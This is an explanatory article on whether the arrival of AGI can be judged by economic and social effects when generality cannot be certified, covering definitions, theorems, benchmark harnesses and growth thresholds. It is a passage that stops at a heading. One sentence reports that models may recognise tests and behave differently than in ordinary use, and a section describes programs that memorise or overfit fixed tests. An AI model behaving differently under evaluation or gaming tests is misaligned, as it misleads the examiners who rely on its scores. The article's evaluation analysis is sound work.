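# Judging the arrival of AGI by its observable effects when it cannot be certified

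## What does it mean to judge AGI by its effects?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. "General" distinguishes it from systems that do only one job, such as a pocket calculator, which beats everyone at arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) explains that how well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can perform. Most definitions of AGI require a good deal of both.

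Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, in an article about military technology. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel made it popular among computer scientists after 2001, and several companies now name AGI as their goal, though they have no agreed test for it. Two prominent researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, declared in 2023 that existing language models already qualified. Others still deny that much stronger systems qualify, even after OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model might be AGI. Better evidence about what the systems can do may not end this dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the leading definitions and finds that they measure different quantities, so a system can pass under one and fail under another even when everybody agrees about its behaviour.

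An effect-based criterion counts advanced AI as having arrived once people observe a stated change in the world, such as much faster economic growth or firms doing most of their work without staff. Such a criterion is attractive because the changes are public. An economist can measure growth without a theory of intelligence or access to a company's computers. It is harder to say whether we can learn anything about the AI from that growth.

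### Internals, behaviour and impact

In a 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group definitions of AGI by whether applying them requires examining a system's internals, its behaviour in controlled settings, or its impact on the world.

The philosopher John Searle gave a clear example of a definition by internals in 1980, when he described "strong AI" as the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. To apply this definition, an examiner would need a way to tell understanding from a good imitation. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, set Searle's definition aside as impractical because scientists have no agreed method for detecting attributes such as consciousness.

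People most often define AGI by behaviour. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined it as matching a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. They took the domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities, and adapted tests designed for people to score AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the scores as 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57 percent for its successor GPT-5, with severe weakness in long-term memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from researchers at Google, offers a similar cognitive framework.

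Narayanan and Kapoor take their example of a definition by impact from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of that work happens outside any laboratory, so they read the definition as describing the state of the world, including how far people have chosen to adopt AI in their organisations. They argue that this makes it useless in practice. OpenAI now relies less on the idea. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles its chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year put more weight on present concerns. Others have proposed numerical impact definitions. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, which evaluates AI systems, mentions $100 billion in profits and 10 percent annual growth in world output.

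A definition of AGI can fall into more than one category, and Gubrud's 1997 definition falls into all three. He described systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" (internals), that can acquire and reason with general knowledge (behaviour), and that people could use in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations where they would otherwise need a human intelligence (impact, or at least potential impact).

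A single system can also meet one category of definition and not another. Aguilera Briones points out that a machine may displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching the worker's mind, and that a machine may match human thinking in an area where nobody pays for the work. Economic value is not a cognitive property, which is a serious objection to an impact definition offered as a measure of cognition. The objection has much less force against people who care about AGI because it would affect jobs, incomes and the pace of discovery, since for them an exam score is only a proxy for those effects.

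### From Turing's game to the economy

The idea of replacing a question about minds with one about something observable is as old as AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" He thought it would be absurd to answer it by working out what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think", because that would leave the matter to an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

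In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The questions may cover almost any field, and his examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The exchange is written because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to look or sound human.

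Turing saw that the game could be unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so different from human thinking that the interrogator spots it at once. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. Failing the game is therefore weaker evidence than passing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets him the same way. It says that we have good reason to credit a machine with intelligence like ours if it can converse competently, but that Turing did not claim that only such a machine could have it.

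Judging AGI by its social or economic effects takes further Turing's idea of replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of their behaviour. His test had an examiner, a fixed session and one machine under examination, and an economy has none of these. This gives the approach advantages over any examination. AI systems deal with real customers, patients and suppliers for years, and their mistakes cost money. Nobody sets the questions, so no developer can train a system to pass a known test.

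Judging AGI by its economic effects gives up the controlled comparison in Turing's test. In that test, the interrogator compares the machine with a human who uses the same channel, so a difference in the result has something to do with the machine. In an economy, interest rates, licensing laws, electricity prices and managers' willingness to reorganise an office all affect whether output rises, and the statistics record only the total. A large enough effect might be good evidence of AGI, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it, since a capable system that nobody uses has no effect. Turing's test has the same asymmetry between success and failure, though probably a smaller one.

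### Actual and potential effects

OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" can describe either an actual effect, that AI systems are doing most of the economy's work and doing it better than people, or a potential effect, that they would do so if people made full use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor read it as a claim about the world as it is. Sarma and colleagues adopt similar wording for their own report and treat it as a matter of measurable task performance, which they distinguish from economic transformation.

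Many writers deliberately choose the potential reading. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Morris and colleagues made "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" one of their six principles for a good definition. They argued that defining AGI by how much labour it replaces requires deployment, while defining it by the ability to replace labour does not. Requiring deployment introduces non-technical hurdles, such as legal, social and ethical ones and concerns about safety. They have a point, since under a strict actual-effect definition a parliament could postpone AGI by passing a licensing law.

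Definitions of transformative AI, meaning AI defined by the scale of the change it brings, show the same split. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires an AI that "precipitates" a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition requires only one that "could lead to" radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, defined three levels of transformative AI and included the word "potential" in each, arguing that nobody can be certain in advance whether a given type of system will bring about a given level of change. That choice is sensible for people who want to discuss a technology before it transforms society.

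This approach has a drawback, though, as an example from Narayanan and Kapoor shows. Suppose a company announces an AI system that can do the work of a medical researcher. Part of that work is running large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that society will not let an AI do this on its own, and they think it should not. The company answers that its system *would* transform medicine if hospitals and regulators let it act freely.

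Hospitals have not let the system work freely, so nobody can observe whether it would transform medicine. Someone has to establish that it could design a sound trial, detect an unexpected side effect and stop when it should. The evidence would have to come from written examinations, simulated patients or small supervised pilots, all of which show behaviour in controlled settings. A definition that seemed to be about the world therefore depends on a claim about a hidden capacity, which somebody must certify by examining the system and giving a reliable yes or no.

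The examiner would have a lot to do under Morris and colleagues' own scheme. They match OpenAI's labour threshold to their "Exceptional" level, at which a system performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They say that placing systems on the scale unambiguously will require a standardised benchmark of tasks, and they discuss what it would need but don't supply one. Aguilera Briones considers "feasibility, not adoption" hard to settle without deployment. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that the broad, real-world capabilities of most concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory.

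An actual-effect criterion for the same company could be that AGI has arrived when AI systems carry out most medical research. Anyone can check this by looking at who runs the trials. If people run them, however, the observer cannot tell whether the system is incompetent or the law forbids it to run them. In the second case, this may be a false negative, where AGI exists but the criterion is unmet. A looser criterion, such as a doubling in the number of new drugs each year, risks a false positive, where the criterion is met without AGI. Larger budgets or more lenient regulators could double the number with no help from AI.

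The distinction between actual and potential effects is less sharp for pilot programs. If one country let AI systems run its drug trials and they did it well, that would be an actual effect there and strong evidence of a potential effect elsewhere. Concluding that they could do the same in other countries would still be an inference about capacity, but one based on far better evidence than an examination could give.

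The two readings also give different dates for the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people build it into widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting a potential effect and the economist an actual one. Only the economist's forecast can be settled from public records, so a criterion based on potential effects lacks the main advantage of judging AGI by its effects.

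### The economic measures

Proposals about growth and jobs rely mainly on four statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, and economists usually adjust it for inflation when measuring growth. Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. The labour force participation rate is the share of the working-age population that has a job or is looking for one. Labour's share of income is the fraction of a country's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent.

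Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI would bring rapid growth, but they accept a qualitative change in the growth rate of GDP as a good proxy for whatever fundamental economic change a person has in mind. However, GDP, productivity, labour's share of income and the participation rate need not move together. For example, an insurer whose ten clerks settle a thousand claims a day might install an AI system, dismiss five clerks and settle the same number of claims at the same price. If we ignore the cost of the system, the firm's productivity would double, and labour's share of its income would fall because the wage bill would halve. The firm's contribution to GDP would not change, and national GDP would rise only if the dismissed clerks went on to produce something elsewhere. The participation rate would fall only if they stopped looking for work.

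## Why can general intelligence not be certified by inspecting or testing a system?

An examiner certifying a system as generally intelligent can inspect the program or test it on tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists several proposed tests, none of which is generally accepted: Turing's game, having a robot make coffee, seeing whether a machine can hold human jobs, and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

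Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the obstacle to certifying general intelligence is mathematical and that better tests will not remove it. The argument has three parts of unequal strength: generality is relative to a choice of tasks, a small change in the tasks can reverse the verdict on whether a system is general, and no computer program could give the right verdict for every system.

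### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar begins with common definitions of AGI. "Human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and each person's competence reflects the tasks they have faced. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if taken literally, since mathematicians have proved that some problems have no general method of solution. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all conceivable problems, so a method that is good at some problems must be bad at others. These definitions become meaningful only once someone specifies which tasks count.

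Majumdar therefore treats AGI as a relation, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system, and T is the family of tasks it may meet. The task distribution μ gives how often each task occurs, Π scores the system's performance on each task, and B is a budget that limits computing power, memory, time, practice and the use of outside tools. The system has AGI relative to these choices if it satisfies nine conditions. The simplest, breadth, requires the system to reach a set score with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from μ, where δ is the failure rate the examiner will tolerate. Other conditions cover learning within a task, applying what it has learned to new tasks, combining skills, using tools and judging its own chances of success.

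The theorem that generality is relative follows almost immediately. If a system does better on one task than on another, and the pass mark lies between the two scores, the system passes when the distribution contains only the first task and fails when it contains only the second. Requiring success under every possible distribution would remove the need to choose one, but because a distribution can consist of a single task, the system would have to pass every task in the family, which no human would do.

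This is all correct, so it is unsurprising that a system can pass one of the definitions in Aguilera Briones's comparison and fail another. But it does not rule out certification. A car's fuel consumption also depends on how the car is driven, and regulators certify it by choosing a driving pattern and publishing it. Majumdar accepts this, calling absolute claims of AGI "not false but undefined" until somebody specifies the tasks and the budget. The paper also concludes that forecasts of AGI's arrival are a category error, but this applies only to forecasts that don't specify the tasks and the budget.

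### How small a change in the tasks can reverse the verdict

A certificate for one distribution of tasks would be of little use if a small change in the distribution could make it void. Majumdar shows that this can happen by taking a system that fails at least one task and changing the distribution so that the examiner sets that task with probability η and otherwise draws a task as before. The size of this change can be measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tasks. This distance is at most η. The system's new failure rate is at least η, so if η is greater than the tolerated rate δ, the system no longer has breadth.

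Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can overturn a verdict of AGI, but the proof needs a change larger than δ, the failure rate the examiner tolerates. A system's failure rate cannot rise by more than the total variation distance between the old and new task distributions. If the limit is 5%, a system that never failed keeps its certificate unless the distribution moves by more than five percentage points, and a system that failed 1% of the time is safe from any change of up to four points. Only a system already at the limit can lose its certificate to an arbitrarily small change. Majumdar's theorem that universal robustness is impossible has the same fault, because its proof counts any positive share of badly handled tasks as a violation, although the condition explicitly allows some.

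A system that does well in testing may still fail often when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an insurer's AI system handles every claim correctly except those for flood damage. In an ordinary year these make up one claim in 2,000, so the system's failure rate is 0.05%. After a serious flood, they make up a fifth of all claims, and the system fails 20% of the time. A certificate giving the ordinary year's failure rate would have been accurate, but that rate depended on the mix of claims as well as on the software.

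### Inspecting the program

Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that an examiner cannot avoid the problem of choosing test tasks by reading a system's abilities directly from its program. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does and not on how it is written. For example, "adds numbers correctly" is a semantic property, but "is less than a page long" is not. Rice proved that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

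Suppose there were a perfect certifier for AGI. Take a program G that qualifies as AGI, and any other program P. Combine them into a program that, given a task, first runs P to the end and then does the task as G would. If P eventually finishes, the combined program behaves like G, and the certifier answers yes. If P runs forever, the combined program never starts any task, and the certifier answers no. The certifier would therefore determine, for every program P, whether P ever finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so a perfect certifier cannot exist.

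Majumdar adds that an AI system cannot run such a procedure either and concludes that any plan in which a system improves itself by certifying each new version as AGI is "ill-posed".

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it leaves open whether somebody can establish the truth about a particular one. The theorem also rules out a universal method for deciding whether programs add correctly, yet we have reliable calculators because engineers can write an arithmetic program so that they can prove it works. The theorem also allows for a certifier that sometimes answers "don't know". A self-improving system could adopt only the new versions it had managed to prove something about.

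The more serious obstacle to inspection is practical and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. Today's language models consist of billions of numbers adjusted by a training process, and nobody arranged them to make proofs about the model easier. An examiner won't find a part labelled "reasoning" whose correctness can be checked line by line.

### Finite lists and fixed budgets

Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's definition includes a budget. If the budget allows one hour per task, the examiner can stop the combined program after an hour and record a failure if it hasn't finished. If the list of tasks is also finite, the examiner can run them all and count the failures, and this procedure always ends with the right answer. Majumdar's proof treats systems with a limited budget as if they were the unrestricted programs of Rice's theorem, which is wrong when the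 list of tasks is finite.

Even when the family of tasks is infinite, an examiner can calculate the failure rate as precisely as necessary, provided that the time limit is fixed and the examiner can calculate how often each task occurs. The probabilities add up to one, so some finite set of tasks accounts for 99.9% of all draws, and a larger finite set for 99.99%. By working through enough tasks, the examiner will eventually reach a verdict unless a quantity lies exactly on the limit set for it.

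*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) responds to a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to avoid undecidability by building only systems that are finite and certain to halt. The paper is about certifying safety, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour an examiner might require. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can determine whether a system has the required behaviour in one fixed finite setting, but denies that this extends to all finite settings.

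The claim that general intelligence cannot be certified rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A sentence of formal logic can describe the complete run of a computer program as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell, and can require that the program halt somewhere in the grid. A finite grid that fits the description exists if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could determine whether a sentence holds in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem. An examiner can check every grid of size ten and then every grid of size eleven, but has no general way to know when it is safe to stop.

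This reply matters for a system that rewrites itself or moves to new hardware, because nobody can list in advance all the configurations it may take. It is much weaker against a certificate that names one version of a system, one machine and one list of tasks. Even a cap on the size of the settings would make their number finite, so it would again be possible in principle to check them all.

Testing a system on every possible case would usually be impractical. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has simple rules and roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. A computer that examined 10¹⁸ positions every second would need about three billion billion years to get through them. Language has even more possibilities to test. If an examiner considered only questions exactly 100 words long, made from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there would be about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings to try, although most would be nonsense.

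Gumbau Mezquita turns this into a trilemma. No verifier can be sound (it never approves a system wrongly), complete (it approves every system that deserves it) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time) all at once in every case. For fixed finite settings, the trilemma depends on an unproved but widely held assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Engineers who need a proof of safety usually give up completeness and build a system simple enough to prove safe. Evaluators of general-purpose AI give up soundness instead, testing the system on a sample of tasks and accepting some risk of being wrong.

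### What a sample of tasks can establish

Majumdar's Theorem 6.6 also limits what sampling can establish. Suppose an examiner draws n tasks at random, sees everything the system did on them, and uses any rule to decide whether it qualifies. There will always be two task distributions, one under which the system qualifies and one under which it does not, for which the examiner's chances of answering correctly add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, so in the worst case sampling would be no better than a coin toss.

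The printed proof does not support this. It starts with an easy distribution, on which the system always succeeds, and creates a mixed one by adding a failing task with probability ε, where ε is greater than the tolerated rate δ. Suppose an examiner says yes only if no failure was seen. Under the easy distribution, the examiner is always right. Under the mixed distribution, the examiner is wrong only if all n draws miss the failing task, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The two probabilities of being right therefore add up to 2 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is always more than 1. If ε is just over 1% and the examiner sets 1,000 tasks, the examiner is right every time under the easy distribution and more than 99.99% of the time under the mixed one.

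The theorem still fails with a different pair of distributions, as long as the examiner can recognise a failure. A run without failures is always more likely when the failure rate is lower, so this rule always does at least slightly better than a coin toss.

A weaker result still holds. Suppose the examiner tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%, and the system's true rate is exactly 1% under one distribution and 1.0001% under another that is otherwise almost identical. The system qualifies only under the first, but over 3,000 draws the difference between the distributions would affect what the examiner sees at most 0.3% of the time. Under any rule, the chance of correctly passing the system in the first case and the chance of correctly failing it in the second therefore add up to no more than 1.003. As the two distributions get closer, the lowest worst-case error any rule can achieve approaches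 one half.

More testing helps, but the number of tasks needed rises sharply as a system's failure rate approaches the allowed limit. To tell a failure rate of 0.9% from one of 1.1%, with a 5% risk of error either way, an examiner needs about 27,000 tasks. Telling 0.99% from 1.01% takes about 2.7 million. Allowing no failures requires fewer tasks, but it rejects systems that should pass. A system with a failure rate of 0.5% is well within a limit of 1%, yet it would have less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

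For systems well clear of the limit, sampling gives useful information. If a system fails one task in a thousand, the chance that it succeeds in all 3,000 of 3,000 independent trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An examiner who sees 3,000 straight successes can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, n trials without a failure put the rate below approximately 3/n at the same confidence. Small tests are much less reassuring. If the system always fails on a type of task that makes up 1% of the distribution, 100 draws will miss that type with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the insurance example, even 3,000 claims from an ordinary year would include no flood claims about 22% of the time.

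These figures apply only to the distribution the examiner drew the tasks from, and only if the draws were independent. If a 3,000-question test consists of 100 slight variations on each of 30 basic problems, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which could only show that the failure rate is below about 10%.

General intelligence is also hard to test by sampling because there is no list of intellectual tasks equivalent to the electoral roll from which a polling company can draw names. An examiner has to decide whether comforting a grieving friend is one task or many, and how much it should count compared with filing a tax return. Two competent examiners could decide differently and reach opposite verdicts without either making a statistical mistake.

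### Systems that fit the test

The calculations also assume that the system has not adapted to the tasks in the test. Majumdar proves that the expected gap between a system's average score on n sampled tasks and its true average is at most √(2I/n), where I is the amount of information the system has absorbed about those tasks. If it has absorbed none, the test score is correct on average. If it has memorised the tasks, the bound is usually so loose that the score could be almost entirely misleading. Majumdar presents this as a limit on what testing can certify, but it is equally a reason to use fresh tasks.

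As an extreme case, Gumbau Mezquita notes that for any finite set of tests fixed in advance, there is a program that stores the right answer to each and behaves wrongly everywhere else. Adding more tests doesn't help if the program's designer knows about them too. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that such a program is unlikely to arise by accident. The designer also has to know the tests beforehand, so an examiner who drew tasks at random after the program was finished would probably expose it quickly.

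*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) provides a less contrived example. It sets out twelve requirements for AGI, with a published test for each. The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals and has to learn to predict what comes next. It must pass all twelve tests. Most of the tests use random inputs, and the system must pass each of these 5,000 times without failing. Šprogar uses 5,000 as a stand-in for infinity because the requirements cover an unlimited number of cases.

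Šprogar then tried to defeat the tests with a program that combined a small neural network, statistics about which signals tend to follow which, a switch between the two, and a built-in preference for explaining a change as the whole pattern moving sideways. None of these parts refers to any test. After Šprogar adjusted the settings in response to earlier failures, the program passed all twelve tests, although by Šprogar's own account it "is not intelligent in any meaningful sense". Šprogar concludes that failing the tests rules a system out, but that passing them proves nothing unless the system's developers did not know the tests.

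Even failing the test may not show that a system lacks general intelligence. One requirement is that the system be unable to learn sequences in which the same signal is active twice in a row, in imitation of the short rest a nerve cell needs after firing. A program that could learn those sequences would fail because it had an extra ability. Another requirement is that the system begin with no knowledge of its environment. Šprogar admits that no test can check this, since comparing fresh copies of a program cannot reveal knowledge that all the copies share.

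Examiners can keep their tasks secret, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tasks are any good. Secrecy also does not fully solve the problem, because models can show signs of recognising that they are being tested, and may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

### One model with two scores

An examiner must also decide what to test, because a language model cannot be tested by itself. It needs a harness, which is software that presents each task to the model, carries out the actions the model selects and determines how much information the model retains.

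The choice of harness made a large difference when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for all companies' models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The testers varied the model's reasoning effort as well.

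| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores for this one model, Astra, range from 17.5% to 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 34 percentage points higher in the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, it scored half as much at low effort as it did with effort set to none. The better results were also cheaper. At high effort, the adapter run cost $18,817 and the standard run cost $40,705.

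OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded an earlier model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and summarising the old messages raised the score of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's response that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

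Both sides have a reasonable case. OpenAI's customers use its models with these memory features switched on, so the adapter better shows what the product can do. But comparing companies requires common conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. In Majumdar's notation, the two harnesses create two different systems A, or perhaps give one system two different budgets B. A rule that certified any model scoring 90% would have passed Astra with one harness and failed it with the other, and inspecting the model could not have determined which result was right.

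People also forget these conditions when they repeat a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 99.9%. Many reports compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the higher score came from the adapter and the lower one from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted making the same comparison in its own coverage. The gap between setups remained in December, when Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, but only with a special setup.

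ARC Prize does not think even a nearly perfect score certifies AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was remarkably efficient on these games. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the definition covers *any* skill, so concluding that Astra meets it would require an inference about tasks it has not been given.

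### What "cannot be certified" implies

The mathematics rules out a procedure that can correctly decide whether any given program is generally intelligent, and a verdict on generality that holds for every choice of tasks. It does not show that AGI is impossible or that the systems of 2026 lack it. Humans have not been certified as generally intelligent either, and they would fail a test that required success at every task.

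Tests can still provide good evidence about stated tasks. An examiner could report that a named version of a system, using a named harness and at most ten minutes per case, handled without error 3,000 claims drawn at random from an insurer's files for the past year. That result would put its failure rate on such claims below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Anyone with access to the system and the files could repeat the test, and the insurer would know to order a new one after a flood, a software update or a change in the law.

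Such reports on law, medicine, engineering and hundreds of other fields would be strong evidence that a system was general, particularly if the examiners chose the fields after the developers had finished the system. But the reports could not remove all doubt, just as repeated experiments cannot fully prove a scientific theory. People could also still disagree about whether the system was AGI if they disagreed about which fields mattered.

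No examiner chooses the tasks an AI system does in ordinary economic use, but those tasks are not a random sample either. Firms give the system the work they expect it to do well and keep the rest for their staff, so a good record in use may be weak evidence of how it would handle the tasks that nobody has yet risked giving it.

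## Would faster economic growth show that AGI had arrived?

Economists can measure growth without listing intellectual tasks or deciding how much each should count, because they weight most products by what buyers pay for them. Several people have therefore proposed a growth rate as the sign that advanced AI has arrived, though their rates range from 10% to 100% a year.

### The proposed thresholds

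Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI compares the change to the agricultural or industrial revolution but gives no rate of growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complained that this leaves the required scale unclear. Their own three levels all require a change that no motivated group could practically reverse:

- Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
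- Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. One key indicator would be a pervasive rise in productivity.
- Radically transformative AI could alter the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

These levels aren't defined numerically either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think society could reach the radical level without any human-level AI, through many separate systems that together do most jobs. In that case, even growth on the scale of the industrial revolution would not show that any one system was generally intelligent.

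Ajeya Cotra quantified Karnofsky's comparison in a 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and 1% a year after it, so she defined transformative AI as software that causes another tenfold acceleration. Growth would have to rise from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. This is a potential effect, because Cotra assumed that people would use the software everywhere it was profitable.

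Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, proposed a rule in 2018 for judging the speed of an AI takeoff. The takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and "fast" if the one-year doubling comes first. Even a slow takeoff would involve average growth of 19% a year for four years, which the world has never seen. The rule measures the speed of the transition, so it doesn't identify when AGI arrives. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has objected to such measures, arguing that the decisive events could happen before growth speeds up at all.

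Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a lower threshold in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He argued that if AI is like the industrial revolution, it should produce similar growth, and that most of the gains should go to the industries that use AI, not to technology companies. He was speaking loosely, and also mentioned 7%, as well as 5% after inflation for developed countries.

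| Proposal | World growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth, for comparison | about 3% | 23 years |
| Nadella (2025) | 10% | 7 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling (2018) | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra (2020) | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling (2018) | 100% | 1 year |

These thresholds would be much less useful if they applied to single countries. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because new offshore oil fields began producing, and China's grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades, largely because China adopted methods that richer countries already used.

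Growth of 10% for the whole world would be much harder to explain without a new technology. Developing countries produce roughly 40% of world output at market exchange rates. If they grew at 10% and rich countries grew at 2%, world growth would be only about 5%. Sustained world growth of 20% or 30% would therefore be strong evidence that machines were doing a great deal of work that people used to do. It is less clear whether AGI would produce such growth.

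### How AGI could make growth explosive

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, argues in his 2026 draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* that AGI would produce explosive growth under the models economists already use. He defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He imagines 100 million such AGIs in the United States, and none elsewhere, each able to do one person's work, with their number doubling every year. He chose 100 million because that is roughly how many advanced AI chips are likely to exist in 2030.

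The model is the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard description of how an economy turns labour and capital into output:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is total factor productivity, which covers technology and everything else that affects how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. The exponent on labour is two-thirds because workers traditionally receive about two-thirds of income. If an AGI is a perfect substitute for a worker, it adds to L.

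Cunningham's draft mistakenly says that doubling labour each year would raise output by a third each year. With capital and technology fixed, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59%.

Growth would then accelerate, because a richer economy can build more capital. Suppose capital is initially worth three years of output, a fifth of output goes into new capital, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If labour doubles every year, output grows by about 60% in the first year, 73% in the fifth and 91% in the ninth. Eventually capital and output also double each year, as Cunningham says.

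Growth would be somewhat slower than this at the start, because people are part of the labour force too. The United States has about 170 million workers, so with 100 million AGIs the total would be 270 million. When the AGIs doubled to 200 million, the total would rise to 370 million, an increase of 37%, and output would grow by about 23% even without new capital. That is already well above Nadella's threshold and within Cotra's range.

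Cunningham also expects technology to improve faster. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, total factor productivity grows in proportion to the growth in research labour. If the number of researchers grew by 100% a year instead of 5%, productivity would grow 20 times as fast. Other economists consider this the most likely route to explosive growth, since each discovery could help produce the next.

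Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth, but he doesn't think slow diffusion would prevent it. Potential output would be doubling every year, so closing even a small part of the gap between actual and potential output would soon mean enormous growth. His conclusion follows from his assumptions, the most important of which is that the machines can replace people in *every* task.

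### How a bottleneck could keep growth modest

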